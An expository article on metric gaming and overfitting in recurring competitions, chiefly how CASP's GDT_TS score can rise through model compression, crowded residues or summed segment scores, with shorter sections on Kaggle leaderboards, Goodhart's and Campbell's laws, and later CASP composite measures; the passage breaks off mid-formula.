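# Metric Gaming and Overfitting to Assessment in Recurring Competitions

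## How recurring competitions work and how their scores can mislead

A recurring competition repeatedly poses the same kind of problem and scores entries with a formula that changes slowly, if at all. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested methods for predicting the shapes of proteins every two years since 1994. Kaggle hosts contests in which entrants predict withheld answers in a dataset. WMT compares machine translation systems every year, and several public leaderboards rank AI models by score. Funders, journalists and entrants treat the results as a measure of how good the methods are.

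Most of these competitions follow the same cycle. Organizers choose the targets, which are the individual items entrants must predict, and either keep the answers secret or pick targets whose answers nobody knows yet. Entrants send in predictions, and a formula called the metric scores each prediction against the true answer. The organizers rank the entrants and publish the results. Entrants then study what scored well and change their methods before the next round. In doing so they learn how to predict better, and also what the metric rewards, which is only partly the same thing.

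### One round of CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape strongly influences what the protein can do. A protein structure describes the shape, in practice as a list of atomic coordinates. Each residue has a central carbon atom, written Cα ("C-alpha"), on the chain's backbone, so the Cα positions alone trace the chain's path through space. Laboratories measure structures by X-ray crystallography, electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance, all of which take time and money. Structure prediction means estimating the coordinates from the amino acid sequence alone.

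The organizers begin by looking for structures that are about to become public. For the seventeenth round, CASP (2026) asked experimenters to propose structures they expected to release before September of that year. Entrants receive the sequence but no information about the structure. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes the seventh round, held in 2006. The largest suppliers of targets agreed that the public archive would hold their structures for three weeks before releasing them. Human teams usually had three weeks to respond, and automatic servers had 48 hours. A team could submit up to five models (predicted structures) for each target and had to name one as its best.

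Software does the first part of the scoring. The best-known CASP metric, GDT_TS, is the share of residues whose Cα atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions, averaged over the four distances. Independent scientists, who may not compete in the category they assess, make the final judgment. In 2006 the organizers also hid the teams' identities from the assessors until the assessors had presented their findings to one another. For the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to serve as a template, the assessors found that GDT_TS was good enough to draw up a shortlist, but they had to look at the models by eye to settle the ranking.

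The organizers present the results at a conference and publish them on the CASP website and in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*. Teams must submit a description of their method, or the assessors will not recognize their work and the organizers will not offer them a talk. This rule helps good ideas spread. AlphaFold2, a deep learning system from Google DeepMind, transformed the 2020 round. Four years later, the large majority of methods contained some version of AlphaFold, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

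CASP grew from 35 groups in its first round to 253 in its seventh. In 2024, 110 research groups sent in more than 128,000 submissions for 101 experimental targets. For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) lists 269 registered groups, of which 186 contributed. Winning also attracts press coverage. At the end of November 2026, the Xinhua article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several tasks at a contest it described as the field's "Olympics". Entrants therefore have reasons beyond scientific curiosity to care about rank.

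### A Kaggle contest: one test set, many scores

A single Kaggle contest contains the whole cycle. In the usual format, which Blum and Hardt (2015) describe in *The Ladder*, hundreds of participants compete for prize money. They get a training set with the correct labels and a test set without them, and they submit a list of guessed labels for the test set. The host scores the list and shows the result on a ranking. Participants can then change their programs and try again on the same test items. An entry chosen using earlier scores is called an adaptive submission, and most serious entries in such a contest are adaptive.

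Kaggle's main protection is to split the test set in two. Scores on one part appear on the public leaderboard during the contest. Scores on the other part stay hidden until the end and produce the private leaderboard, which decides the prizes. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of a handbook for Kaggle competitors, explains that the split is usually random, or by date for time series, and that entrants receive the test items without knowing which part each belongs to. In some recent contests Kaggle has withheld the test items themselves and released only a few samples. Before the deadline, each entrant picks a few entries, usually two, for the final ranking. Packt notes that Kaggle's staff then check that everyone followed the rules before the result becomes official. Kaggle also limits how often entrants may submit and, to some extent, how many digits of the score they see.

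In practice, Kaggle differs from CASP in the feedback it gives. A CASP team learns its scores after the season has closed, when the answers are public and the targets can no longer serve as a blind test, and the next round uses new proteins. A Kaggle entrant may collect dozens of scores on the same items within weeks, and each score reveals a little about the withheld labels. Blum and Hardt point to numerous Kaggle forum posts about public leaderboard scores that turned out to be inflated when the final scores appeared.

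### Four ways a score can mislead

People often use "gaming" for anything that makes a score look better than the work behind it. The term covers four problems worth separating because they have different causes and remedies.

| Problem | Example | Do fresh targets cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The metric rewards the wrong thing | A predicted protein earns a high GDT_TS because its Cα atoms are in place, although the side chains, the parts of the residues that stick out from the backbone, point the wrong way. | No |
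| Entrants reuse the test items | An entrant submits fifty versions of a program, keeps the one with the best public score, and falls down the ranking when the private scores appear. | Yes |
| The winner is the luckiest of many entries | A hundred equally good entrants each have a 70% chance of getting any one of 100 questions right, and the top scorer gets about 81. | No |
| The answers leak | A laboratory releases a structure before the prediction deadline, and a team finds it. | Only in part |

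The first row covers metric gaming in the strict sense, which means raising the score while what it should measure stays the same or gets worse. It need not be deliberate. A team that tries many changes and keeps those that raise the score will keep some that only suit the formula, and nobody on the team may notice.

Reusing test items leads to test-set overfitting, where a method does better on those items than on new items of the same kind because someone made choices using scores on the reused set. The score can be too high even if the metric is perfect. Fresh targets prevent this because no one can choose a method based on scores that don't exist yet. Kaggle's private leaderboard gets much of the same benefit by withholding scores instead of finding new items. As Blum and Hardt observe, this protects the final ranking but not the public one.

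A competition can use new targets each round and still keep the same metric. Moult and colleagues noted in 2007 that CASP's two main measures had been stable for several rounds, and without that stability rounds could not be compared. For CASP17, the organizers still planned to evaluate results by the previous round's criteria where possible, alongside any new ones. A team can therefore learn over a decade which kinds of predictions score well on GDT_TS, even if every protein is new.

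Luck can also inflate the winner's score in any single round, even when the targets are new. In the table's third example, the winner's score is eleven points too high although nobody has done anything wrong. New targets do help readers who compare several rounds. A group that won by chance will probably not win again, so a group's staying near the top is harder to attribute to luck.

A target is safe from leaks if its answer does not yet exist anywhere, but for most blind targets, somebody in a laboratory already has the structure. Moult and colleagues call leaks a particular problem of the sixth round. In the seventh, even with tighter deadlines and the three-week hold, the organizers canceled four of 104 targets because information about them came out early. On Kaggle, the leak is more often a clue to the answer that the sponsor accidentally left in the data. Packt says such leaks are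 frequently found in Kaggle contests despite careful checking. A program that relies on the clue can rank highly but be of little or no use to the sponsor, who will not have the clue when making real predictions. Newly collected data would contain the same clue if the sponsor prepared it in the same way.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two older observations from social science describe what happens to a number once people act on it. The first is the British economist Charles Goodhart's claim that a stable pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, published by Radix UK, traces the claim to a paper on monetary management that he gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975.

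In a first-person account reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and looked for a measure of the money supply to guide policy. Each country chose the measure that had so far tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart describes his remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. His explanation is that people change their behaviour when the method of control changes, and that authorities like to show they have met their targets. Chance may also have played a part, because a measure picked for having the best record so far will often owe some of that record to luck, which is the third problem in the table.

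The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means a goal, not an item to predict. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, and probably too strong. The essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

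The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studying public programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979, first published in 1976), Campbell argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" affect the indicator and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors earned money according to pupils' gains on a test and ended up teaching the answers to particular test questions. Campbell's conclusion goes further by including damage to the activity itself. Applied to a competition, his law predicts that the ranking will become less informative and that research effort will drift toward whatever the metric measures.

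Neither law predicts how large the decline will be or when it will occur. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, focus on the stage at which "further optimization is ineffective or harmful", so optimization may have worked at an earlier stage. They also distinguish several mechanisms behind Goodhart’s law. Determining how far the link between score and quality has weakened in a given competition requires measurement.

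### Why a rising score is not evidence of gaming

Tuning to the metric means changing a method because the change raises the score, whether or not it improves the prediction. Every competent entrant does this, and it helps fields improve, because a reasonable metric goes up when predictions get better, and a team that ignored its scores would have little idea which experiments had worked. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone whether a change improved the predictions or only raised the score.

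CASP has evidence of progress beyond its scores. In 2020, with the arrival of AlphaFold2, the median GDT_TS of the best model for each protein passed 90 out of 100. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that computed structures are now accurate enough that experimenters can sometimes use them to correct minor errors in their own. This is evidence against the suspicion, which Strathern's sentence might raise, that the field had only learned to score well on the formula. In the 2024 round, an assessor compared how well the computed and experimental models fitted the raw microscope data, and suggested possible improvements to three of the experimental structures. GDT_TS could not have shown this because it takes the experimental structure as correct. An assessor in 2006 had used a similar practical test, asking whether predicted structures were good enough to help crystallographers solve real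 ones.

Scores can also stall or rise for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the methods. Between 2022 and 2024 the best scores for single proteins hardly moved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attributed this to experimental uncertainty, since predictions for most proteins probably already agree with the experiments as closely as they can. If so, a further rise in GDT_TS on those proteins would mean very little. For complexes of several proteins, the score for contacts between the parts rose slightly over the same period. The assessor thought some of the gain may have come from a slightly easier set of targets, which can happen because each round uses new ones.

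## How GDT_TS is computed and how it can rise without a better prediction

GDT_TS (Global Distance Test, Total Score) runs from 0 to 100 and uses only the Cα atoms. Several of the ways it can rise without a better prediction follow from the arithmetic.

### Superposition and the formula

A protein has no natural origin or orientation, so the coordinates of a perfectly predicted shape can still be shifted and rotated relative to those of the experimental structure. The scoring program therefore starts by laying the model over the experimental structure. This step, called superposition, can rotate and shift the model but not bend or stretch it.

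GDT_TS involves four such searches, one for each distance. For a distance d, the program looks for the placement that brings as many Cα atoms as possible within d of their true positions. In the notation of Poleksic (2015), in *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve*, rescaled here to percentages, the result is

P(d) = 100 × max over τ of (number of residues i with |aᵢ − τ(bᵢ)| ≤ d) / n

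where aᵢ is the measured position of residue i, bᵢ is its position in the model, τ is a rotation combined with a shift, and n is the number of residues. The score is the plain average of four of these percentages:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose the best placements bring 40% of the residues within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 75% within 4 Å and 90% within 8 Å. Then GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 75 + 90)/4 = 66.25.

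If a single placement is used for all four distances, GDT_TS can also be computed by scoring each residue separately and averaging the results. A residue within 1 Å of its true position scores 1, one between 1 and 2 Å scores 0.75, one between 2 and 4 Å scores 0.5, one between 4 and 8 Å scores 0.25, and anything farther away scores 0. This makes it easier to see how moving an atom changes the total.

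The older measure, root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom and its true position. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. Suppose two models of a 100-residue protein are compared, with the superposition held fixed for simplicity. In model A, 90 residues are 1 Å from their true positions and a tail of ten residues is 30 Å away. In model B, every residue is 6 Å off. RMSD is about 9.5 Å for A and 6 Å for B, so B looks better even though none of its residues are in the right place. GDT_TS is 90 for A and 25 for B. Assessors adopted GDT_TS in the third round of CASP, in 1998, because stray segments like A's tail affect it less, according to *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (Li, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2016).

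This tolerance makes computing GDT_TS a hard search problem. The best exact algorithm that Poleksic knew of takes time that grows with the seventh power of the protein's length for each distance cutoff. LGA, the program CASP uses, approximates the score, and its estimates differ from the true GDT_TS in about 10% of cases.

### What four thresholds leave out

GDT_TS measures accuracy coarsely because it uses only four distance cutoffs. An atom's score doesn't change when the atom moves from 7.9 Å to 4.1 Å from its true position, which is a large improvement, but it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the atom moves from 2.01 Å to 1.99 Å.

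Poleksic built an example of the second kind, using two almost identical models of a bundle of helices. In both models, half the residues are within 1 Å of their correct positions. The other half are exactly 2 Å away in the first model and very slightly more than 2 Å away in the second. The first model's GDT_TS is 87.5 and the second's is 75, however small the difference between the models becomes. In another constructed example, the model that is worse by any reasonable standard gets the higher GDT_TS.

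In CASP8, held in 2008, one model submitted for target T0482 could be laid over the experimental structure with every residue within 8 Å. This was not possible for any other model, even at 10 Å. The model ranked thirteenth by GDT_TS, but first and second by two other comparison programs. Poleksic claims only that the ranking depends heavily on where the four thresholds fall, not that thirteenth was wrong, and proposes measuring the area under the whole P(d) curve instead. CASP has kept the four-threshold design, although in 2006 it added a stricter variant, GDT_HA, with each distance halved.

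The "true" positions are also somewhat uncertain, because proteins flex. Li and colleagues represented each of 59 high-resolution X-ray structures and 33 NMR structures from three rounds of CASP as a set of slightly different versions, then scored the submitted models against every version. Laboratories already deposit such sets for NMR structures. For X-ray structures, the researchers generated them by simulation, constrained by the original data. The typical standard deviation of GDT_TS peaked at 0.3 points for X-ray targets and 1.23 for NMR targets. A half-point lead on a single NMR target therefore means very little, even if nobody has tuned anything.

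### Why crowding can pay

GDT_TS credits a residue for lying near its own true position and deducts nothing if residues that belong elsewhere lie there too. Sadreyev, Shi and colleagues (2009), in *Structure similarity measure with penalty for close non-equivalent residues*, compare this to a physical force that has attraction but no repulsion. They argue that the design made sense when most models were poor and assessors were looking for anything good in them, but became a weakness once many models were largely right.

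The weakness matters most when a modeler is unsure where residues belong. In 2008, much of structure prediction worked by copying the known structure of a related protein, called a template. When the template is a distant relative, a modeler may know roughly where a helix runs but not which residue sits at each point along it.

Suppose a residue has three equally likely positions on a line, 3.9 Å apart, and the rest of the protein fixes the superposition.

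| Guess | Mark if the truth is the left point | Mark if it is the middle | Mark if it is the right point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Left end | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.583 |

Each guess has the same one-in-three chance of being exactly right, but the middle does better on average because it misses by less. Choosing it is reasonable so far, and a biologist forced to choose might well want the middle position too.

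A team can sometimes raise its expected score by placing a residue where the residue cannot be. For example, the tip of a loop might stick out 7 Å from a central point in one of six equally likely directions: up, down, left, right, forward or back. Any two of these positions are at least 9.9 Å apart. A team that picks one of them scores 1 for the tip if it is right and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.167. A team that puts the tip at the central point, where it knows the tip is not, scores 0.25 every time. If it places the rest of the loop the same way, the predicted loop collapses into a clump that no real chain could form.

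Sadreyev and colleagues describe the same choice for loops, and a similar one for helices whose residues might be shifted by a position or two. They liken it to the minimax rule in game theory, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An extended loop can end up far from the true structure if it points in the wrong direction, even if its shape is correct, while a collapsed loop is never very far off.

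### Shrinking a whole model

The more surprising finding was that a modeler need not know which parts are uncertain. Shrinking everything a little can be enough.

Sadreyev and colleagues first tested this on known structures rather than predictions. From a database, they took about 27,000 pairs of protein domains (compact units within a protein) that were distantly related and only loosely similar in shape. They treated one member of each pair as the model, moved all its atoms evenly toward its centre, by up to 10%, and recalculated GDT_TS at each step. On average, the score did not fall until compression reached about 5%. In 40% of the pairs, mild compression raised it.

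Shrinking a model by five per cent visibly distorts it. An atom 15 Å from the centre moves inward by 0.75 Å, and the distance between neighbouring Cα atoms, which bond geometry keeps close to 3.8 Å, drops to about 3.6 Å.

The second test used 125 models that Robetta, an automatic server, entered in CASP8 for targets whose only known relatives were distant. The researchers chose Robetta because its models had little local distortion before compression. Compression raised GDT_TS for 48 of them, again roughly 40%.

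RMSD has a similar weakness, and there the algebra is short enough to show why. Let the model and the true structure be equally spread out, with a root-mean-square distance R from atom to centre, and let D be the RMSD between them. If every coordinate in the model is multiplied by c, the average squared error becomes

c²R² − 2c(R² − D²/2) + R²

which is smallest when c = 1 − D²/(2R²). This is always less than 1 unless the model is perfect, so an imperfect model of the right size can always lower its RMSD by becoming slightly too small. With R = 15 Å and D = 4 Å, the best shrinkage is about 3.6%. The gain is tiny, from 4.00 Å to about 3.96 Å, and it disappears at about 7%. GDT_TS counts atoms within thresholds instead of averaging squares, so these figures do not carry over exactly. They do suggest that the effect comes from measuring distances after superposition and is not a quirk of the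 four cutoffs.

Both experiments show a property of the formula. No one could have tuned the pairs of natural proteins, and the researchers themselves squeezed the Robetta models.

### A score with a penalty

Sadreyev and colleagues proposed a corrected score, TR, for "total score with repulsion". It begins with the ordinary mark for each residue, s₀, which is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The program then looks around the residue's position in each of the two structures and counts the residues of the other structure that have no business being there, leaving out the correct partner and that partner's immediate neighbours in the chain. If n1, n2 and n4 are the numbers of such intruders within 1, 2 and 4 Å, the penalty is

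p = (n1 + n2 + n4) / 3

The program averages the penalties from the two structures and subtracts this average from s₀, with a minimum of zero. TR is the sum of these reduced scores divided by the length of the target. The penalty has no 8 Å term because other residues in a real protein are often that close.

A residue 1.5 Å from its true position normally scores 0.75. If each structure also has one intruder 3 Å away, both penalties are 1/3 and the score falls to about 0.42. Atoms clumped together as a hedge might each have scored 0.25 without the penalties, but will probably score nothing with them.

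The researchers tried several weights for the penalty and kept the one that best matched experts' judgments of which models looked abnormal. In the compression tests, TR fell steadily and much faster than GDT_TS. It also fell faster when they twisted the backbone at random, but by a smaller margin.

Across the CASP8 targets, TR and GDT_TS had a correlation of 0.99, mostly because some proteins are far easier to predict than others and both scores are high on the easy ones. The researchers averaged the scores of the ten best server models for each target, so each target contributed one point to the comparison. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the two scores are interchangeable or that the flaw is harmless.

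GDT_TS and TR can be highly correlated across targets and still differ by several points on some of them. If five hypothetical targets had average GDT_TS scores of 30, 50, 65, 80 and 95 and TR scores of 28, 44, 58, 76 and 94, the correlation would be above 0.99, but TR would be seven points lower than GDT_TS for the middle target. CASP8 had the same pattern, with the largest gap in the middle of the range, where models are based on distant templates. Very bad models score too low to lose much, and very good ones have few misplaced residues.

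A ranking depends on differences between groups on the same targets, which the correlation barely measures. On the 67 CASP8 domains open to both human teams and servers, the group in second place by total GDT_TS led the group in fourth by about 0.4 points per domain. By TR, it trailed that group by about one point and dropped to seventh among the original top ten. It fell that far partly because the groups from third to seventh by TR were almost level. Even so, a scoring change that barely affects the correlation can reorder the groups just below the top.

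### What submitted models looked like

Sadreyev and colleagues found some CASP8 server models that had high GDT_TS scores but contained regions no real protein would have, with Cα atoms too close together, clashing side chains and broken hydrogen-bond patterns. In one of the two examples they illustrate, a server had squashed a helix along its axis, which raised the model's score. In the other, the distances between neighbouring residues were acceptable, but the helix was bent so that its residues gathered around one point. An assessment of CASP5 had already noted such crowding, and Sadreyev and colleagues thought it had become more pronounced since. They do not say how many models were affected.

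David Baker, a co-author of the paper, led a group that competed in CASP8, and his laboratory developed Robetta. His stake in the competition is a reason for some caution about the paper's choice of illustrations, but not about the compression experiments, which anyone with the structures could repeat.

In September 2008, another competitor, kevin_karplus (2008), made a related complaint on CASP's forum about "bad models built on good CA traces" in the previous round, CASP7. In these models, the Cα atoms were well placed but the rest of the protein was poorly modelled. He thought GDT was fine for weaker models but wanted new measures to distinguish good models from great ones. He also admitted that he might like the alternative scores under discussion because they ranked his own server second.

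None of this shows that anyone compressed a model on purpose. Sadreyev and colleagues suggest that a program trained to raise GDT_TS may pack atoms into a smaller volume, which its developers need not have intended. A program can also produce crowded models without using the score. For example, averaging the coordinates of candidate structures that disagree produces a model more compact than the candidates.

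There is little evidence of tuning to GDT_TS in particular. *Sorting protein decoys by machine-learning-to-rank* compared programs that try to pick the best structure from a set of candidates. On models from CASP11, the programs did better when judged by GDT_TS than by TM-score, a related measure that gives credit on a smooth scale instead of in steps. The paper attributes this to most of the programs competing in CASP, where GDT_TS is the official metric. But on a second set of candidates, the two measures gave much the same result. If the programs had been tuned to GDT_TS, the advantage should have appeared there too.

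### Models submitted in pieces

Another complaint from CASP8 was about how the scoring software was applied. A participant wrote on the forum that some groups had submitted a model as two or more separate segments, and that the published score for the domain was the sum of the segments' scores. On domain T0476_1, one group's two segments scored 37.64 and 16.38, and their total of 54.02 was well above every other group's score. On T0405_2, a server's segments scored 17.79 and 13.58, and their total of 31.37 was also the highest.

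Adding the pieces' scores is a mistake because the program superimposes each piece separately. The total then doesn't depend on whether the team correctly predicted how the pieces fit together, which is often the hard part. The participant described what he called, with some irony, his trick to win CASP. A team could cut its model at the end of every helix and strand and score close to 100 on any target, because a helix on its own looks much like any other.

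The participant recalculated the rankings using only the best piece of each model and got slightly different top tens. That method is too harsh because a single placement may fit parts of both pieces. If the two pieces of T0476_1 had been scored together as one rigid model, the score would have been between 37.64 and 54.02, depending on how well the group had arranged them.

This is one competitor's reading of the published tables, not a finding by the organizers. Summing would inflate a score and, if he read the tables correctly, it did so for at least two entries. The two groups may not have been seeking the extra points, since a team that doesn't know how two halves of a protein fit together has an honest reason to submit them separately. The competitor also doubted that people would want to use the trick.

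### From model scores to a group's rank

To rank groups, CASP has to combine results over dozens of targets that vary in difficulty. Larger proteins, for example, tend to score lower because small errors add up along the structure. If CASP simply added up raw GDT_TS, the hard targets would largely determine the ranking, because groups may all finish within a point or two of each other on an easy target but be spread over forty points on a hard one.

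CASP uses z-scores instead. A model's z-score is its score minus the average for that target, divided by the standard deviation. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the results page for the fourteenth round in 2020, sets out four steps:

1. Calculate z-scores from the raw scores of all the models being compared on a target.
2. Remove the outliers, meaning models with a z-score below −2.
3. Recalculate the average, the standard deviation and the z-scores without them.
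4. Raise any z-score below a chosen floor, either −2 or 0, to the floor.

Steps 2 and 3 keep a few very low scores from distorting the scale. Suppose nine models score 54, 56, 58 and so on up to 70, and a tenth scores 5 because of a software fault. The faulty model lowers the average and increases the standard deviation, so the best model's z-score is only about 0.8, compared with about 1.5 without the faulty model.

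A z-score measures a model against the other entries, so a small lead can make a large difference to the score when the entries are nearly the same. If the standard deviation on a target is 0.6 points, a lead of 0.6 points adds as much to the z-score as a lead of ten points on a target where the standard deviation is ten. A 0.6-point lead is only about half of the 1.23-point uncertainty that Li and colleagues found for NMR structures. Such small differences between entries are no longer unusual. In the sixteenth round, in 2024, nearly all groups produced good models for most targets and the differences were minimal, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

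A group may submit five models, so the assessors also have to decide which to count. Counting the best of the five removes much of the reason to hedge within a model. In the three-position example above, a team can submit one model for each position and be sure that one is right. But the score then doesn't show whether the team could tell which one was right. In the 2024 round, many leading groups put their best model first only slightly more often than the 20% expected from picking at random. When Yuan and colleagues ranked groups by first models alone, the public AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place, and its result was not statistically worse than the winner's.

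A ranking can average a group's z-scores or add them up. Averaging rewards a group for skipping targets it expects to do badly on, an objection also made by the forum participant who complained about segments. In the 2020 results, the group FOLDYNE submitted a model for one domain out of 92 and got a z-score of 0.73. It ranked 6th of 146 groups by average z-score, but by summed z-score it ranked 128th with a floor of 0 and 144th with a floor of −2.

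When z-scores are summed, a missing domain counts as the floor value, as the totals from CASP show. The group Elofsson predicted 58 of the 92 domains with an average z-score of 0.26, which adds up to about 15. With a floor of −2, the 34 missing domains subtract 68, which left the group with −52.8 points in 79th place. With a floor of 0, the missing domains and the group's below-average models all count as 0, and the group had 26.4 points and 67th place. Under either floor, submitting a model never lowers a group's total, because the worst possible model counts the same as a missing one.

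The floor also determines how much a poor prediction lowers a group's total. Suppose one group scores +1 on every target and another alternates between +2 and −2. Over ten targets with a floor of 0, the steady group gets 10, and so does the erratic group, with five scores of +2 and five zeros. With a floor of −2, the same predictions give the steady group 10 and the erratic group 0.

In 2020 the choice of floor did not change the top five groups. AlphaFold2's total was 244.02 under both floors, so it was not below average on any domain. The choice mattered more lower in the table, where FEIG-R3, which submitted models for all 92 domains, was 12th with a floor of 0 and 20th with a floor of −2.

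A floor of 0 is reasonable because it lets groups try risky methods without being ruined by the failures, and CASP assessors have often used it. Yuan and colleagues tried both floors for the 2024 round and gave priority to −2 because it separated the groups better. Most targets were now predicted correctly and the groups differed only subtly, so they thought it important that a method produce a good structure every time. They considered −2 lenient too, since without any floor a single failed or missing model could lower a group's score far more. They also divided each protein's weight equally among the parts they scored separately, so that a protein with four parts did not count four times. Two of the proteins with the most parts had similar structures, and without this weighting, a group that happened to do well on one would have been rewarded eight times for much the same success.

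## How CASP's assessors have changed the scoring

CASP's assessors decide which scores to combine and where to set the z-score floor, and they have changed the combination of scores many times since 2006. Most of the reasons they gave concern progress in the field. Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall that early assessments centred on whether prediction methods were useful at all, while recent ones mostly address how close the field is to not needing experiments. GDT_TS suited the first question because it gives credit for a roughly correct backbone, but it is much less informative when dozens of groups get the backbone right.

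### Beyond the Cα trace

In its seventh round, in 2006, CASP added GDT_HA, a stricter variant of GDT_TS with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Suppose every residue in one model is 0.4 Å from its true position and every residue in another is 0.9 Å away. Both models get a GDT_TS of 100, but their GDT_HA scores are 100 and 75. The new score could separate good models from very good ones. Like GDT_TS, it used only Cα atoms and had no penalty for crowding.

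The same round also introduced a score for how much a model would help crystallographers. An X-ray experiment measures the strength of the diffracted beams but not their phases, and computing an image of the molecule takes both. In a method called molecular replacement, a crystallographer takes a similar structure, rotates and shifts it until it best explains the measurements, and calculates the phases from it. A predicted model can serve as the similar structure. The score is the log-likelihood gain, which measures how well the model explains the diffraction data. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* (Croll, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) justifies the score on the grounds that people want models for particular purposes and that molecular replacement is one of the most common. Two of the paper's authors work on molecular replacement software.

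The assessors of the eighth round, Keedy and colleagues, called their 2009 paper *The other 90% of the protein*, meaning the atoms that GDT leaves out. They introduced six measures that use the full model. Four compare the model's backbone hydrogen bonds, side-chain hydrogen bonds, side-chain end positions, and rotamers (the few arrangements a side chain normally adopts) with those in the experimental structure. The other two test only whether the model looks like a real protein. One of these is the MolProbity score, which structural biologists already used to check experimental structures.

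MolProbity counts atoms that overlap, backbone angles that real proteins rarely have, and unusual side-chain arrangements, then combines the counts into one number, with lower being better. Croll and colleagues describe a score under 1.5 as typical of a good structure and one above about 2.5 as a reason for caution. The program doesn't use the experimental structure, so a completely wrong model can get an excellent score. Keedy and colleagues guarded against this by applying the six measures only to models with above-average GDT and averaging the result with the GDT ranking.

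Ranking models of the hardest proteins by eye takes experts a long time, and the results depend on who does it. The quality control score (QCS) came out of the ninth round in 2010 as an attempt to automate that inspection. *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* (Read, Sammito and colleagues, 2019) describes QCS as combining the relative lengths, positions and orientations of the helices and strands with the distances between Cα atoms.

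The local distance difference test, lDDT, avoids superposition. It takes the pairs of atoms from different residues that lie within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure, finds what share of these distances the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. This helps with flexible proteins. If a model has two equal halves, each perfect but joined at the wrong angle, a superposition can fit only one of them and GDT_TS may be little more than 50. lDDT stays high because most of the short distances lie within one half or the other. Croll and colleagues trace lDDT to the ninth round, and by the eleventh, in 2014, assessors were using it with a MolProbity term.

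lDDT has a gap of its own. The list of pairs comes from the experimental structure, so two atoms that should be 20 Å apart are not on it. If a model puts them side by side, lDDT does not count that error directly, although it will usually notice that other distances are wrong. Assessors have generally dealt with such gaps by combining several measures.

### The composite of CASP12

The assessors of template-based models in the twelfth round, in 2016, ranked groups by a weighted sum of five z-scores:

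S = ⅓ z(GDT_HA) + ⅑ [z(lDDT) + z(CADaa) + z(SG)] + ⅓ z(ASE)

CADaa compares the areas over which residues touch, using all atoms. SG, or SphereGrinder, compares the surroundings of each residue in the model and in the experimental structure. Each team also submits an estimated error for every atom, and ASE, the accuracy self-estimate, measures how well these estimates match the real errors. A third of the weight therefore goes to the overall fold, a third to local structure and a third to the accuracy of the team's error estimates.

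Croll and colleagues kept this formula for their main ranking in the thirteenth round, in 2018, and defended the large weight on ASE, arguing that someone using a model needs to know which parts to trust. On target T1002-D3, for example, the best model from Baker's Rosetta server had a log-likelihood gain of 989, slightly less than a rival's 1,053. When the assessors used the server's error estimates to blur the unreliable parts of the model, its gain rose to 3,186.

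The assessors also checked whether teams could exploit ASE, since a group with poor models might score well on it simply by declaring large errors. Removing ASE changed the order of the leaders, but the assessors saw no sign that large declared errors had moved inaccurate models far up the ranking.

Among the top groups, including ASE in the formula affected A7D the most. A7D, the name under which DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold, ranked fourth with ASE and first without it. CASP had asked for error estimates in ångströms without saying whether an atom's error was relative to its own domain or to the whole protein chain. A7D reasonably chose the whole chain, so many of its estimates were 10 to 100 times larger than the assessors expected. The unclear instructions may have lowered A7D's rank more than any rival's tuning did.

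The refinement category, in which teams receive a good model from an automatic server and try to improve it, shows more directly that entrants respond to what the formula counts. The refinement formula had never included ASE, and when Read and colleagues tried adding it in 2018, they found that several groups had not provided usable error estimates. Two Baker groups and one Zhang group had entered a constant zero or one. Another group's numbers were left over from an earlier step in its software and measured something else. The rules required the estimates, but Read and colleagues think some groups left them out because assessors had not traditionally used them for refinement.

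### A top-ranked model with impossible bonds

The CASP12 composite score had no term for whether a model was physically plausible. Croll and colleagues suspected that distance-based measures were too lenient now that more and more groups were scoring well, so they added measures based on torsion angles.

A torsion angle describes rotation about a bond. Two of them, φ and ψ, determine the backbone's path at each residue, and only some combinations occur often in real proteins. These combinations make up the favoured regions of the Ramachandran plot. A third angle, ω, describes the twist of the peptide bond between one residue and the next, which is almost flat and nearly always in the *trans* form. The flipped form, *cis*, occurs in about 5% of prolines and 0.03% of other residues, and experimenters have almost never observed a stable twist of more than 30°.

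If the model's angle differs from the true one by Δ, the error is

Γ = (1 − cos Δ) / 2

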